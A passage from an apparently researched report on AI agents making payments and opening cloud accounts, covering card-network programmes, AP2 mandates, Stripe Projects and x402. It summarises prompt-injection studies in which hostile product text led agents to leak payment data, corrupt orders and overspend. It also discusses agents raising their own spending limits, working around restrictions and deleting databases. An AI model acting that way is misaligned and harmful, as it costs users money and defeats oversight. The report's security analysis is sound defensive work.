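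Visa's European figures also need to be read with care. Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents were making live purchases on independent merchants' websites, whereas earlier tests had used controlled shops. It was working with over 30 card issuers and listed 31 that had completed such purchases, including Barclays, ING and Revolut. It named only four merchants: lastminute.com, Frasers, Cleverbridge and BrickDepot. Visa did not say how many purchases agents had made, and lastminute.com's chief executive described his company's part as a pilot.

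All these European purchases used Visa's payment passkeys, partly to meet the European rule on multi-factor authentication. Visa says each purchase was linked to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. The agent chose the product and started the payment, but a person still had to confirm it with a phone. These trials therefore show that an agent can get through a real shop's checkout with a cardholder's help, but not that it could do so alone.

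Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect is meant to bring in more businesses. After connecting to Visa once, a company can offer or accept agent payments with Visa cards and, where available, cards from other networks. It also supports several agent protocols besides Visa's own. Mastercard's guide describes the Visa service as a pilot with partners including Amazon's cloud business, with general release planned for June 2026.

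Visa also runs Agentic Ready, a programme in which it says banks and payment companies test agent payments with live cards and real merchants. On 18 November Visa extended it to merchants and the firms that process their payments, with more than 140 participants. Much of the work reported so far therefore prepares for purchases the companies expect later.

Purchases by agents are still a tiny part of Visa's business. PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had 5.2 billion payment credentials in use by October 2026 and nearly 50 AI partners in production. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, so ten million purchases by agents would be only about one in 28,000. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, notes that Visa did not disclose how many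 of its transactions came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected the agent business to remain "very small" relative to the whole company over the following year.

Mastercard's managers give a similar account in The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. They say volumes are not yet significant but are rising every week, and they expect holiday shopping to speed up adoption. Hobart-Williams also reports that research Mastercard cited in July estimates that agents are involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value. By that estimate, the average purchase involving an agent is about half the size of the average online purchase. The estimate covers all agent-mediated shopping, so it doesn't measure how much went through the card networks' new systems.

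Customers' reluctance may be part of the reason. In a Visa survey from September 2026, 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

### Agents that never register

Fourez writes that Mastercard's framework ensures that only verified agents can initiate transactions. This may well be true of payments with Mastercard's agentic tokens, but it is not true of card payments in general. An agent that knows Anna's ordinary card number can type it into a checkout page, just as she can.

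Mastercard accepts in its guide for merchants that some agents will not be registered with any card network. It names OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent as examples, all open-source agents that people run themselves. It describes their users as real consumers and advises merchants not to block an agent merely because it is unregistered. Instead, it advises them to apply their normal checks for online card payments: the security code, the billing address and 3-D Secure. An unregistered agent may therefore face the phone prompt that a registered one can skip.

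An agent can also pay with a temporary virtual card number, which works once and which the shop treats like any other card. Mastercard told analysts that it does not support these numbers as a solution and sees them as an interim step towards full tokens. It has also launched Agentic Trust Intelligence, which helps banks and merchants assess purchases by any AI agent. This suggests that unregistered agents can pay too.

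Signed requests do not reliably keep out impostors either, because each website decides how to treat visitors without a signature. Under Mastercard's checklist, the merchant blocks a request with an invalid signature but sends one with no agent signature to its ordinary bot filter. An impostor may therefore get further by omitting the signature than by forging one.

How much this matters depends on how well the ordinary filter works. DataDome sent 698,214 websites a request with a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visitor, falsely naming ChatGPT. Anyone can copy this string, but OpenAI publishes the network addresses that its agent uses, so the websites could have detected the false label. DataDome found that 79.7% let the request through without a block or a challenge, and 17.8% stopped it.

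The result shows that most of the websites did not check the label, but it is limited evidence about payments. DataDome requested a page and did not try to buy anything. It sampled reachable websites in general, and many of them may have had nothing to sell and no reason to turn visitors away. It also reports no comparison with the same request sent without the ChatGPT label, so the false name may have made no difference at many of the websites. DataDome, which profits when websites worry about such visitors, nevertheless presents the figure as the share of websites that are unprotected. A website that required a valid signature from any visitor claiming to be ChatGPT would have blocked the request, because DataDome does not have OpenAI's private key.

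An agent with no consenting person behind it would probably find it easier to pay through the ordinary checkout than to get an agentic token. To get the token, it would have to deal with a certified agent company and pass as the cardholder, perhaps with a passkey on the cardholder's phone. At the ordinary checkout, an agent with stolen card details faces only the shop's filter, the bank's fraud checks and, where the shop uses it, 3-D Secure.

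## AP2 and Verifiable Intent: signed proof of what the user allowed

A payment token can enforce Anna's spending limit, but it doesn't show a shop what she asked her agent to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced on 16 September 2025, adds this information through signed mandates. It works with cards and stablecoins. AP2 also changes the human check of clicking "buy". Anna can give her approval before the exact order is known, and her agent can complete the purchase while she is away.

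### Two mandates, each in two forms

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and by what method, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Version 0.1 used intent, cart and payment mandates instead, and some researchers still use those names.

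Either kind of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate states the user's limits before there is an order. A closed mandate authorizes one finished order, which it identifies by a hash of the checkout, the merchant's signed list of items and prices. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Both closed mandates contain the same hash, so they can only belong to the same order.

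AP2 has three roles besides the agent and the merchant. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a token for one of them. The merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is a screen, for example in a banking app, that shows the user a mandate and asks for approval. It must run on ordinary code without a language model, because an agent that controlled the screen could show Anna one order and get her approval for another.

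| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs | Who receives and checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Items and merchants the user allows | The user, or the agent company after the user approves | Merchant |
| Closed checkout | One finished order | As above if the user is present; the agent if not | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits such as a maximum amount, a payee or a date | The user, or the agent company after the user approves | Credential provider, payment processor and, where there is one, card network |
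| Closed payment | One amount to one merchant for one order | As above if the user is present; the agent if not | Credential provider, payment processor and, where there is one, card network |

If Anna is present at the end, she sees the finished order and approves the closed mandates herself, so the agent doesn't need open ones.

Who signs for the user affects whom a shop has to trust. In one version, her phone holds a credential from an outside issuer, such as her bank, and her approval produces a signature with the matching key. In the other, the agent company signs with its own key once its app has recorded her approval. A shop that accepts the company's signature is trusting the company to have asked her and to have kept the key where the agent can't use it.

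### Two concert tickets while Anna is away

Suppose Anna wants up to two concert tickets at no more than $150 each. They go on sale on Friday morning, when she will be on a plane. AP2 version 0.2, released in April 2026, added a "Human Not Present" flow for purchases like this. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* also uses the example of buying tickets the moment they go on sale.

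Her request doesn't quite fit the standard limits in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The item rule requires an exact quantity, and the price rule limits the total payment. The closest single permission is exactly two tickets for at most $300 in total. Under this permission, the agent cannot buy one ticket if only one is left, but it can buy one for $120 and another for $180. Fees count toward the total, so two $145 tickets with a $15 fee on each would exceed the limit at $320.

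Anna could instead sign two pairs of mandates, each for one ticket at up to $150. That matches her request, but the agent would place two orders and the seats might not be together. A developer could also define a new limit on the price per ticket, but merchants whose software didn't recognise it would have to treat it as failed.

The documentation could also lead to an expensive mistake, because it defines the cap in cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A developer who followed the definition would enter $300 as 30000. If the credential provider's software read that number as dollars, Anna would have allowed $30,000.

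Say she settles for two tickets at $300 in total. The purchase then runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate with the acceptable tickets, the quantity and the merchant, and an open payment mandate with the $300 cap and the same merchant. Both contain the agent's public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can use them.
2. The trusted surface shows Anna both mandates. She approves them with her fingerprint, the surface signs them, and she leaves for the airport.
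3. On Friday the agent puts two $140 tickets in a cart, and the merchant signs the checkout.
4. The agent writes two closed mandates for this $280 order and signs them with its private key.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures, the amount and the payee, and returns a payment token.
6. It sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks that the order matches both the checkout it signed and the limits Anna approved.
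7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The processor and the merchant each send a signed receipt.

If the merchant or the credential provider cannot tell whether the order meets one of Anna's limits, it can return an error, and she then has to approve the finished order herself. A merchant may also insist on her approval when the request doesn't name a specific product. In one of AP2's examples, the user asks for tickets close to the main stage. No standard limit covers closeness, so somebody has to turn that request into a list of acceptable tickets before the user signs.

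### Which breaches the checks catch

Signatures and hashes catch tampering, such as a changed amount in Anna's open mandate. A thief who copies the mandate cannot close it without the agent's private key. If a criminal attaches Anna's closed payment mandate to a different order, or the merchant changes the order after the agent has signed, the hashes don't match.

They don't catch an agent that overspends, because its signature is genuine. To catch this, the merchant and the credential provider have to compare the order with Anna's limits. The merchant should refuse if the agent tries to buy three tickets, and the credential provider should refuse if it tries to pay $360. Both must run these comparisons in ordinary code, so that hostile text that misleads the agent cannot make them accept an order outside those limits. The card networks' tokens can already cap an amount, but AP2 also lets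 the merchant check the items.

Double purchases are harder to prevent. An agent could sign two closed mandates for $280 each before it has a receipt for either. AP2's rules forbid this, and its documentation tells developers to block it with ordinary code inside the agent. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. If none of them did, and hostile software controlled the agent's key, Anna could pay $560 on a $300 permission.

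An agent with no consenting person behind it cannot make a valid open mandate without a user's credential or an agent company willing to vouch that a user agreed. AP2 leaves merchants to decide which agents to trust, and it does not establish a user's legal identity. Stolen card details also still work at ordinary checkouts, which don't require a mandate.

### What Verifiable Intent adds

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. AP2 sets out how agents, shops and payment companies exchange permissions. Verifiable Intent is a format for evidence of those permissions, and it can also work with other protocols.

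The evidence comes in layers. According to Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, the card issuer signs the first layer, which links a consumer's identity to a card and lasts about a year, and the user signs the second, which contains the limits. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, says the complete record combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction.

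Anna's bank could therefore check that a key linked to her card had signed the $300 limit, without relying on the agent company's logs. Each company can also receive only the details it needs, so the bank doesn't have to learn which concert she is going to. AP2 already allows much of this when an outside issuer provides the user's credential. Verifiable Intent mainly adds a common form of proof that works whichever protocol the agent used.

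It is less clear whether this proof can stop a bad purchase or only document it. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that companies can check the record at checkout, while the payment passes through the network, or when the issuer decides whether to approve it. A bank that checked the record could refuse a $360 order before any money moved. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) classes the proof as an audit tool that cannot prevent a transaction. That seems too strong for purchases outside the user's limits, but it is right for bad purchases inside them. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a draft, version 0.1.

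### The FIDO working groups

On 28 April 2026 Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, which will use them as starting points for common standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) divided the work between two groups:

- The new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group deals with how users delegate actions to agents. Its chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.
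- The Payments Technical Working Group is developing specifications for purchases by agents. Its chairs come from Mastercard and Visa.

Companies that would have to accept each other's agents and payments are therefore writing the rules together. No consumer organisation is among the chairs or vice-chairs, although the standards will affect what evidence consumers have in a dispute.

The alliance gave no date for draft specifications when it announced the work, as PPC Land noted. Kaushik's later post on the alliance's website explains how the two contributions fit together but adds no technical rules. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider shopping standard that Google and several large retailers launched, includes AP2 mandates as an extension, according to UCP's documentation.

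### Attacks that leave the signatures valid

An attacker who can mislead the agent into signing the wrong mandate doesn't need to forge one. One way to do this is prompt injection, in which an AI model treats hostile text on a web page or in a message as an instruction.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, place such attacks in a wider scheme, based on 142 papers, standards, industry reports and other documents. They sort the threats to agents that handle money into five classes:

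- agent integrity, such as hostile text that changes what an agent does
- transaction authorization, or whether a payment had valid permission
- trust between agents
- market manipulation, for example by agents that act together to move prices
- regulatory compliance

Mao and colleagues also identify 12 routes by which a failure in one part of a system causes harm in another without breaking the second part's own defences. A misled AP2 agent fits this pattern, because all the mandate checks work but the user still loses money. Mao and colleagues call three routes more speculative because fewer studies support them directly. They focus mainly on payment by blockchain and between programs, so their scheme shows what could go wrong with AP2 but not how often it would.

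*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tried to measure this with an AP2 shopping agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Asked for outdoor basketball shoes, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first in ten attempts without hostile text. When a product description contained hostile text, the agent ranked the attacker's product first in all ten attempts, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the user's wishes. In a separate test, a dishonest user got the agent to reveal another customer's data in two of ten attempts.

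The experiment was small and used a single shopping request. An attack with a 75% success rate would succeed in all ten trials about 6% of the time. Debi and colleagues measured the ranking, not completed purchases, and the flow they tested requires the user to approve the order.

Louck and colleagues ran a larger test in September 2026 on AP2's own sample agent, with the code of version 0.2 unchanged. They put hostile text in merchants' product descriptions and tried three attacks:

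- The agent requested another customer's payment methods in 90% of 50 attempts.
- It produced a corrupted order, for example with an extra item or a changed price, in 56% of 50 attempts.
- It recommended a more expensive product because of a false factual claim in 73.3% of 90 attempts.

The first two rates come from the third round of rewording, so they show what a persistent attacker can achieve. The earliest wording succeeded in only 32% and 14% of attempts. The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample's default model, while the 73.3% is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The same false claims misled the older model in 23.3% of attempts.

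The success rate of false claims varied widely by model. They worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. They worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41.1% of attempts and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. Claude often checked availability with the merchant or declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn to resist false claims, but AP2 does not require agent companies to use one that does.

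The problem also appeared in a finished product, Google's consumer assistant. When the assistant read a web page with a false claim, it recommended the more expensive item in 7 to 12 out of 12 trials, depending on the claim's wording. It never did so when the page had no such claim. When Louck and colleagues pasted the strongest wording directly into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. It seems better protected against false claims in the chat than against those on web pages, where a shopping agent gets its information. In this test, the assistant only recommended products and did not buy anything.

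The live runs on AP2 used the sample agent for when the user is present, and that agent's mandates contain no limits. Louck and colleagues then checked whether the limits in the "Human Not Present" sample would have stopped the harm found in separate runs with 27 models.

| Result of the hostile text | Cases | Effect of a payee list and a price cap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a different payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all |
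| Price raised from $349 to about $401 | 534 | A cap at the requested price rejected all |
| Extra item, same total | 597 | The cap accepted all |
| More expensive product | 567 | A tight cap rejected all; a generous one let them through |

This is the best available evidence that limits help. The comparison left out AP2's rule for items, so in that respect it understates AP2's protection. The rule requires an exact quantity from an approved list, so a merchant that applied it should reject an extra item. But nobody has yet tested live whether hostile text can steer the "Human Not Present" agent to a worse product within its limits.

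In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined the protocol more broadly, listing 48 threats to version 0.2 and rating eight as high in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they demonstrated all eight on a system they had built. They, too, concluded that valid signatures don't ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information behind it.

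*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for gaps in the rules of AP2 and three other protocols. The study modelled them in software that searches for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a forbidden result, such as two payments from one permission. It found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies across the four protocols. Because these are in the rules, better AI models would not fix them, though clearer rules could.

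Most of this evidence comes from sample code and laboratory systems, so it shows that the attacks are possible but not how much money users have lost. Google has accepted one of Louck and colleagues' reports, about a leak of other customers' payment methods, as a moderate-severity bug and is working on a fix.

### Permission without good judgement

Suppose the concert has seats at $90 and $149, and both are on Anna's list. A false notice on the merchant's page lists the cheaper seats as sold out, so her agent buys two at $149. The order comes to $298, so it passes every check, even though Anna has paid $118 more than she needed to.

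Her signature proves that someone with her key allowed these seats at up to $300, and the agent's signature proves that its key was used to approve this order. Neither shows why the agent chose these seats, and both would be just as valid if it had compared every seat in the hall. A stronger signature would not help, because nothing in the signed order is false. The agent may also choose badly when nobody is trying to mislead it, as the models in Visa's shopping benchmark often did.

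People also fall for false claims that a product is scarce, and a card payment has never proved that the cardholder chose well. But if thousands of agents run on the same model, one sentence on a product page could mislead many of them before anyone notices, while one person's mistake affects one purchase.

AP2's designers accept that agents will make such mistakes. They assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on limits to keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded", in the words of AP2's documentation. This works well for Anna. If the double-purchase rule holds, her agent can spend at most $300, at a merchant she approved, on tickets for a concert she wants to see. With her ordinary debit card number, it could have spent whatever her bank allowed.

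The protection depends on how narrow the limits are. A user who allows any of 500 kitchen products for up to $2,000 gives a dishonest merchant much more room to cheat. Permissions also add up. With ten open mandates of $300 each, Anna could lose $3,000. The designers recommend short expiry times and a screen where users can see and manage their active mandates. Limits are also optional. Louck and colleagues note that AP2's software finds no violation when the list of limits is empty, so an agent company that forgets to fill it in gets no warning.

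As an additional safeguard, they propose that the agent ask first when the user has set no budget and it picks the more expensive of two suitable products. This rule flagged all 68 manipulated orders in their test. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases of more expensive products, all of them without a budget. Because a budget counts as approval under this rule, the agent would not have asked Anna about the $149 seats.

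AP2's designers also rely on the audit record. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what Anna allowed, what the merchant offered and what the agent accepted. If the agent had bought three tickets, these records would show that the merchant failed to apply her limit. For the $149 seats, they help the merchant, since Anna had approved those seats at that price. The false notice might not appear in anything either side signed, in which case she would have to prove it some other way. AP2 provides evidence for such disputes, but others, such as the card networks, decide who bears the loss.

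## Stripe Projects: agents that open cloud accounts

AP2 covers single purchases, but an agent that builds a website for its principal needs lasting accounts with a company that hosts the site and perhaps with others that store its data and register its address. Each company would normally ask a person to fill in a form, confirm an email address and enter a card number. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and Stripe announced a protocol that lets an agent do most of this instead. This is close to buying computing power, one step in the AI Security Institute's self-replication tasks.

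### From catalogue to access key

Suppose Anna sells travel guides online and already takes payments through Stripe. She asks a coding agent, which writes and runs software, to build a new website and put it online. The agent uses Stripe Projects, a tool that it controls by typing commands. As Cloudflare (2026) describes the process, it runs as follows:

1. The agent requests a catalogue of services, which the participating companies, called providers, publish in a form that software can read. It picks hosting and a web address from Cloudflare. Anna doesn't need to have heard of the company.
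2. Stripe vouches to Cloudflare for the signed-in user. If no Cloudflare account exists under Anna's email address, Cloudflare opens one. If she already has an account, she sees an OAuth page that asks her to give the tool access.
3. Cloudflare returns an access key, a secret code that lets the agent use the account.
4. For anything that costs money, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token backed by Anna's card.
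5. The agent registers the address and uploads the website.

The second step replaces the sign-up form. Cloudflare relies on Stripe's check of Anna's identity instead of doing its own. In *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*, Lahtinen (2026) explains that Prisma, a database company, accepts Stripe's check because a Stripe business account has a KYC-verified email address that belongs to a real person. Anna therefore passed the check in advance, as she did at her bank.

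Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role and vouch for those users in the same way. Its announcement sets no minimum for how much the platform must know about them, and a platform that has only an email address for each user can vouch for much less than Stripe can.

Stripe's catalogue has grown quickly. An early list had 32 providers, and the one in Stripe's manual in November 2026 had 66. Between the two, Banna counted 49 in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* and reported that agents made 70% of certain requests through Stripe's command-line tool. Many agents evidently use Stripe's software, but Banna doesn't say how many accounts they have opened.

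### The steps left to a person

Cloudflare says that a human must accept its terms of service and that the process needs no other human step. That is true only once a person has set everything up. Stripe's own instructions leave several tasks to the user:

- **Signing in to Stripe.** If a browser window opens for this, Stripe tells the agent to stop and wait until the user has finished.
- **Proving who they are.** Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for companies that build the service into their own products, warns that account owners may have to give their legal name and date of birth and enter a code sent by email.
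- **Adding a payment method.** Stripe requires one before the first paid plan, and the user enters it on a Stripe page.
- **Opening up existing accounts.** The user has to approve access to any provider account they already hold.
- **Answering a provider's own questions.** Some providers want further details, such as a verified email address.

Most of these tasks come up once. Stripe advises users to sign in, link their provider accounts and add a card before they start the agent, so that no browser windows interrupt it. After that, the agent may not need Anna.

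Stripe's tool has an option that accepts a provider's terms without asking the user, and another that answers confirmation prompts automatically. Stripe intends both for scripts and agents. Cloudflare says a human must accept its contract, but an agent using the first option can accept it instead, perhaps without anyone having read it.

Stripe is stricter with companies that offer the service inside their own products, which so far is possible only in a private preview. It tells them to get the user's fresh approval before connecting a provider, creating or removing a service, or raising a spending limit. The user should see the price, the terms and the limit first, and approve again if any of them changes. Stripe also tells these companies not to let a coding agent contact the underlying system directly. It has no comparable list of approvals for people like Anna, who run the tool on their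 own computers.

### What $100 a month buys

Cloudflare's announcement says that an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider unless the user raises the limit. The current default is less certain. Stripe's manual explains how to set a limit but doesn't give a default, and Kernel, a provider of cloud-based web browsers, warns agents that the default is often $50.

A limit of $50 or $100 is enough for a small project. Lahtinen lists paid database plans at $10, $49 and $129 a month. Anna's agent could buy the $49 plan under either limit, with $1 or $51 left for extra use. Stripe would refuse the $129 plan and Kernel's $200 plan because they exceed both limits.

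A month has about 730 hours, so $100 keeps a server running all month only if it rents for less than 14 cents an hour. AI chips cost far more. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train and run AI models, $100 would pay for 40 hours with one chip or five hours on a server with eight.

An agent would also have to find a provider that rents AI chips. Of the 66 providers in Stripe's table, 14 offer hosting and two offer computing power, but none is listed as renting AI chips. The table's categories are broad, so a provider may still rent them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that also rents out chips to run them, was on the early list but is missing from the November table. OpenRouter is in the November table, but it sells access to models that run on other companies' chips. An agent could buy a model's answers there, which is different from renting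 a machine and copying its own weights onto it.

The total bill can be much higher than the limit for each provider. If the agent used all 66 providers and spent $100 with each, Anna would owe $6,600 a month, or $3,300 with a $50 limit. What Stripe calls a global limit doesn't change this, because Stripe applies it to each provider separately. Lahtinen, an engineer at one of the providers, misreads it as a single cap across the whole project.

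To keep the total near $100, Anna has to account for providers she doesn't plan to use. Suppose she wants only Cloudflare and Prisma and gives them limits of $60 and $40. The global limit still applies to each of the other 64 providers, so the agent could add a third and spend up to $100 there. If she also lowered the global limit to $1, she could owe at most $164.

### Overspending

Cloudflare gives the example of an agent that starts buying dozens of web addresses. If each cost $12, a $100 limit would stop Anna's agent after eight. The limit works because Stripe enforces it on the payment token instead of relying on the agent to keep count. According to Lahtinen, Stripe rejects a plan that costs too much before anything changes, and counts charges for extra use toward the same limit. Render, a hosting company, says each provider gets its own token, so one provider can't charge against another's.

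Anna's agent may be able to raise the limit itself. Stripe's *projects billing* gives a one-line command for setting a new amount. The agent uses the same tool and signed-in session as Anna, and Stripe's instructions for the command don't mention a password or a prompt on her phone. Unless Stripe adds such a check in practice, an agent that reaches its limit can enter a higher number, much as the Claude models in Anthropic's October report worked around restrictions. The limit is therefore good protection against an agent that miscounts, but much weaker against one that tries to get around it.

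Stripe warns companies that it controls only whether a provider may charge, and that they shouldn't assume a service will either stop or continue after they reach the limit. One provider might take Anna's website offline, while another leaves it running.

An agent can also do damage without spending anything. It can remove a database with one command, and Prisma deletes it immediately. Banna says that agents work in a separate development environment by default, so an agent that does something unintended won't affect the live website. But another one-line command switches environments, so the separation prevents accidents but does little to stop an agent that chooses to use the live database.

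Hostile text could lead the agent to that decision. Stripe's tool can collect notes that providers have written for AI models and save them in a file for the agent. In its guide for companies, Stripe says to treat these notes as untrusted and never let them trigger actions or bypass approval. A dishonest provider would first have to get into the catalogue, which makes this attack harder than planting a false notice on a shop's page.

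### A stolen login, or no person at all

A thief who takes over Anna's Stripe session gets access to more than one account. Her linked providers stay linked until she removes them, and the thief can also open accounts in her name at providers she has never used and charge them to the card on file. The spending limits still apply, but the thief can probably raise them as easily as the agent can.

Anna can find out by checking her card statement or Stripe's breakdown of spending by provider. Cleaning up may take longer. Stripe warns that unlinking a provider does not delete the services there and may not cancel the access keys, so she may have to contact each provider herself. The tool also saves the keys unencrypted in a file on her computer. Anyone who copies that file can use the services without her Stripe login.

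An agent with no consenting person behind it would have trouble opening a cloud account this way, because it would need a Stripe account and, for any paid plan, a payment method. Free plans need no card, so Stripe's identity check is the main barrier to those. If Stripe requires only a name, a date of birth and an emailed code, its check is lighter than a US bank's, although the requirements vary by country and type of account. A criminal could also pass the check once on behalf of many agents.

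Such an agent might do better with an ordinary sign-up, which most providers presumably still offer. An email address and a stolen card number may be enough if the agent can get past bot detection. Ordinary sign-up is also risky for people with genuine cards, because spending limits are often optional. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers set a monthly limit for each project but doesn't require one. AWS enforces these limits more firmly than Stripe enforces its own, because only the project's owners can change them and AWS pauses the project when spending reaches the limit.

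| | Ordinary cloud sign-up by card | Stripe Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The provider collects an email address and card details | Stripe vouches for the signed-in user |
| Card | The user enters it at each provider | The user enters it once, and each provider gets a token |
| Spending limit | Optional at AWS | $100 by default according to Cloudflare, often $50 according to Kernel, for each provider |
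| Who can change the limit | Project owners, at AWS | Apparently anyone who can run commands in the signed-in session |
| What happens at the limit | AWS pauses the project | Stripe refuses further charges; the provider decides what happens to the service |
| What a stolen login opens | One provider's account | Every linked provider, and new accounts elsewhere |

Stripe Projects removes most of the friction of opening an account for Anna's own agent, and adds a spending limit that she might not otherwise have set. It also gives an agent acting alone another way to open an account, though probably a harder one than the existing way.

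### Do cloud companies have to know their customers?

Cloudflare can rely on Stripe to vouch for a customer's identity partly because cloud companies, unlike banks, have traditionally been free to decide how much identification to require. The AI policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim pointed out in 2023 that US cloud providers had no general duty to verify their customers. They proposed KYC checks for customers who buy very large amounts of computing power, such as the amount needed to train a leading AI model.

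On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce published its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which was broader in one respect because it would have applied to foreign customers whether or not they were large buyers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify these customers' identities, keep records, and tell the government when foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

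The proposal defined a customer as any individual or entity that contracts for an account. If an agent opened an account for a foreign principal, the principal would be the customer, as under the bank rule. The proposal defined the people behind a company as anyone who substantially controls it or owns at least 25% of it. It is unclear whether the department ever adopted the proposal, so cloud companies may not have these duties now.

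A newer US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does require some customer checks, but its purpose is to stop companies in China and certain other countries from renting advanced US chips in data centres elsewhere. The bureau, part of the Department of Commerce, runs US export controls. The rule took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

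Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in those countries or with an ultimate parent based there. This measures the chips' combined computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres that share work across a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites.

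A foreign data centre that wants US chips has good reason to find out who its customers are, because its supplier has to know too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's KYC checks, including whether companies from the restricted countries own or control its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before it ships anything. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and says that in that case the law presumes the supplier knew of a banned use.

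The bureau had already made KYC against unauthorized remote access a condition of some chip export licences, in a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule still marks a change of policy, because the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WilmerHale also notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. Companies that object to the rule could cite that support against the rule.

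None of this creates a general duty to identify customers. The rule covers chips in data centres outside the United States, and the required checks focus on which country a customer's owners come from. They would not show whether a person had approved an agent's purchase. The amounts also differ greatly, since 750 chips at the assumed $2.50 an hour would cost about $1.4 million a month, nearly 14,000 times the default limit in Cloudflare's announcement. A foreign data centre may have to ask even small customers about their owners so it can calculate the total capacity it provides to restricted companies. But the rule does not require a US company that rents a small server to an agent to find out who is behind the agent. Any check is up to that company or the platform vouching for the user, and a host that takes stablecoins may not make one.

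## x402: payments that need no account

A host can accept stablecoins from an agent through x402, a payment protocol that the US cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. The agent requests a file, a search result or computing time and pays for it in the same exchange of web messages, without opening an account or entering a card number. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe replace the old checks with new ones, but x402 leaves out most checks.

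x402 is named after 402, one of the web's status codes, like the 404 that a browser shows for a missing page. According to Visa, engineers set aside code 402, "Payment Required", in 1997, but fixed card fees made very small purchases uneconomic. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) notes that card processors charge at least 30 cents plus a percentage. A seller who charged two cents would therefore lose money on every sale.

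### Buying one fare record

Suppose Anna's agent needs past air fares for her travel website, and a data company sells them at two cents a route. Cloudflare's *x402*, a guide for developers, describes the steps:

1. The agent asks the company's server for the fares.
2. The server replies "402 Payment Required" and gives the price, the token it accepts, the blockchain and the address to pay.
3. The agent uses its wallet's private key to sign a permission that moves two cents to that address. It then repeats the request with the permission attached.
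4. The server passes the permission to a facilitator, a service that checks that it is valid and submits it to the blockchain.
5. After the payment settles, the server sends the fares and a confirmation.

The token is almost always USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. The facilitator usually pays the blockchain's fee, so the agent needs no other cryptocurrency. Galaxy points out that facilitators never hold the buyer's money or private key. They can't change the amount or the recipient either, because the agent has signed both. A seller can also submit payments itself, without a facilitator.

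Coinbase no longer controls the standard. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced a new body to look after it. The foundation declared the body operational in July, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Circle. The protocol can in principle carry card payments too.

### The missing checks

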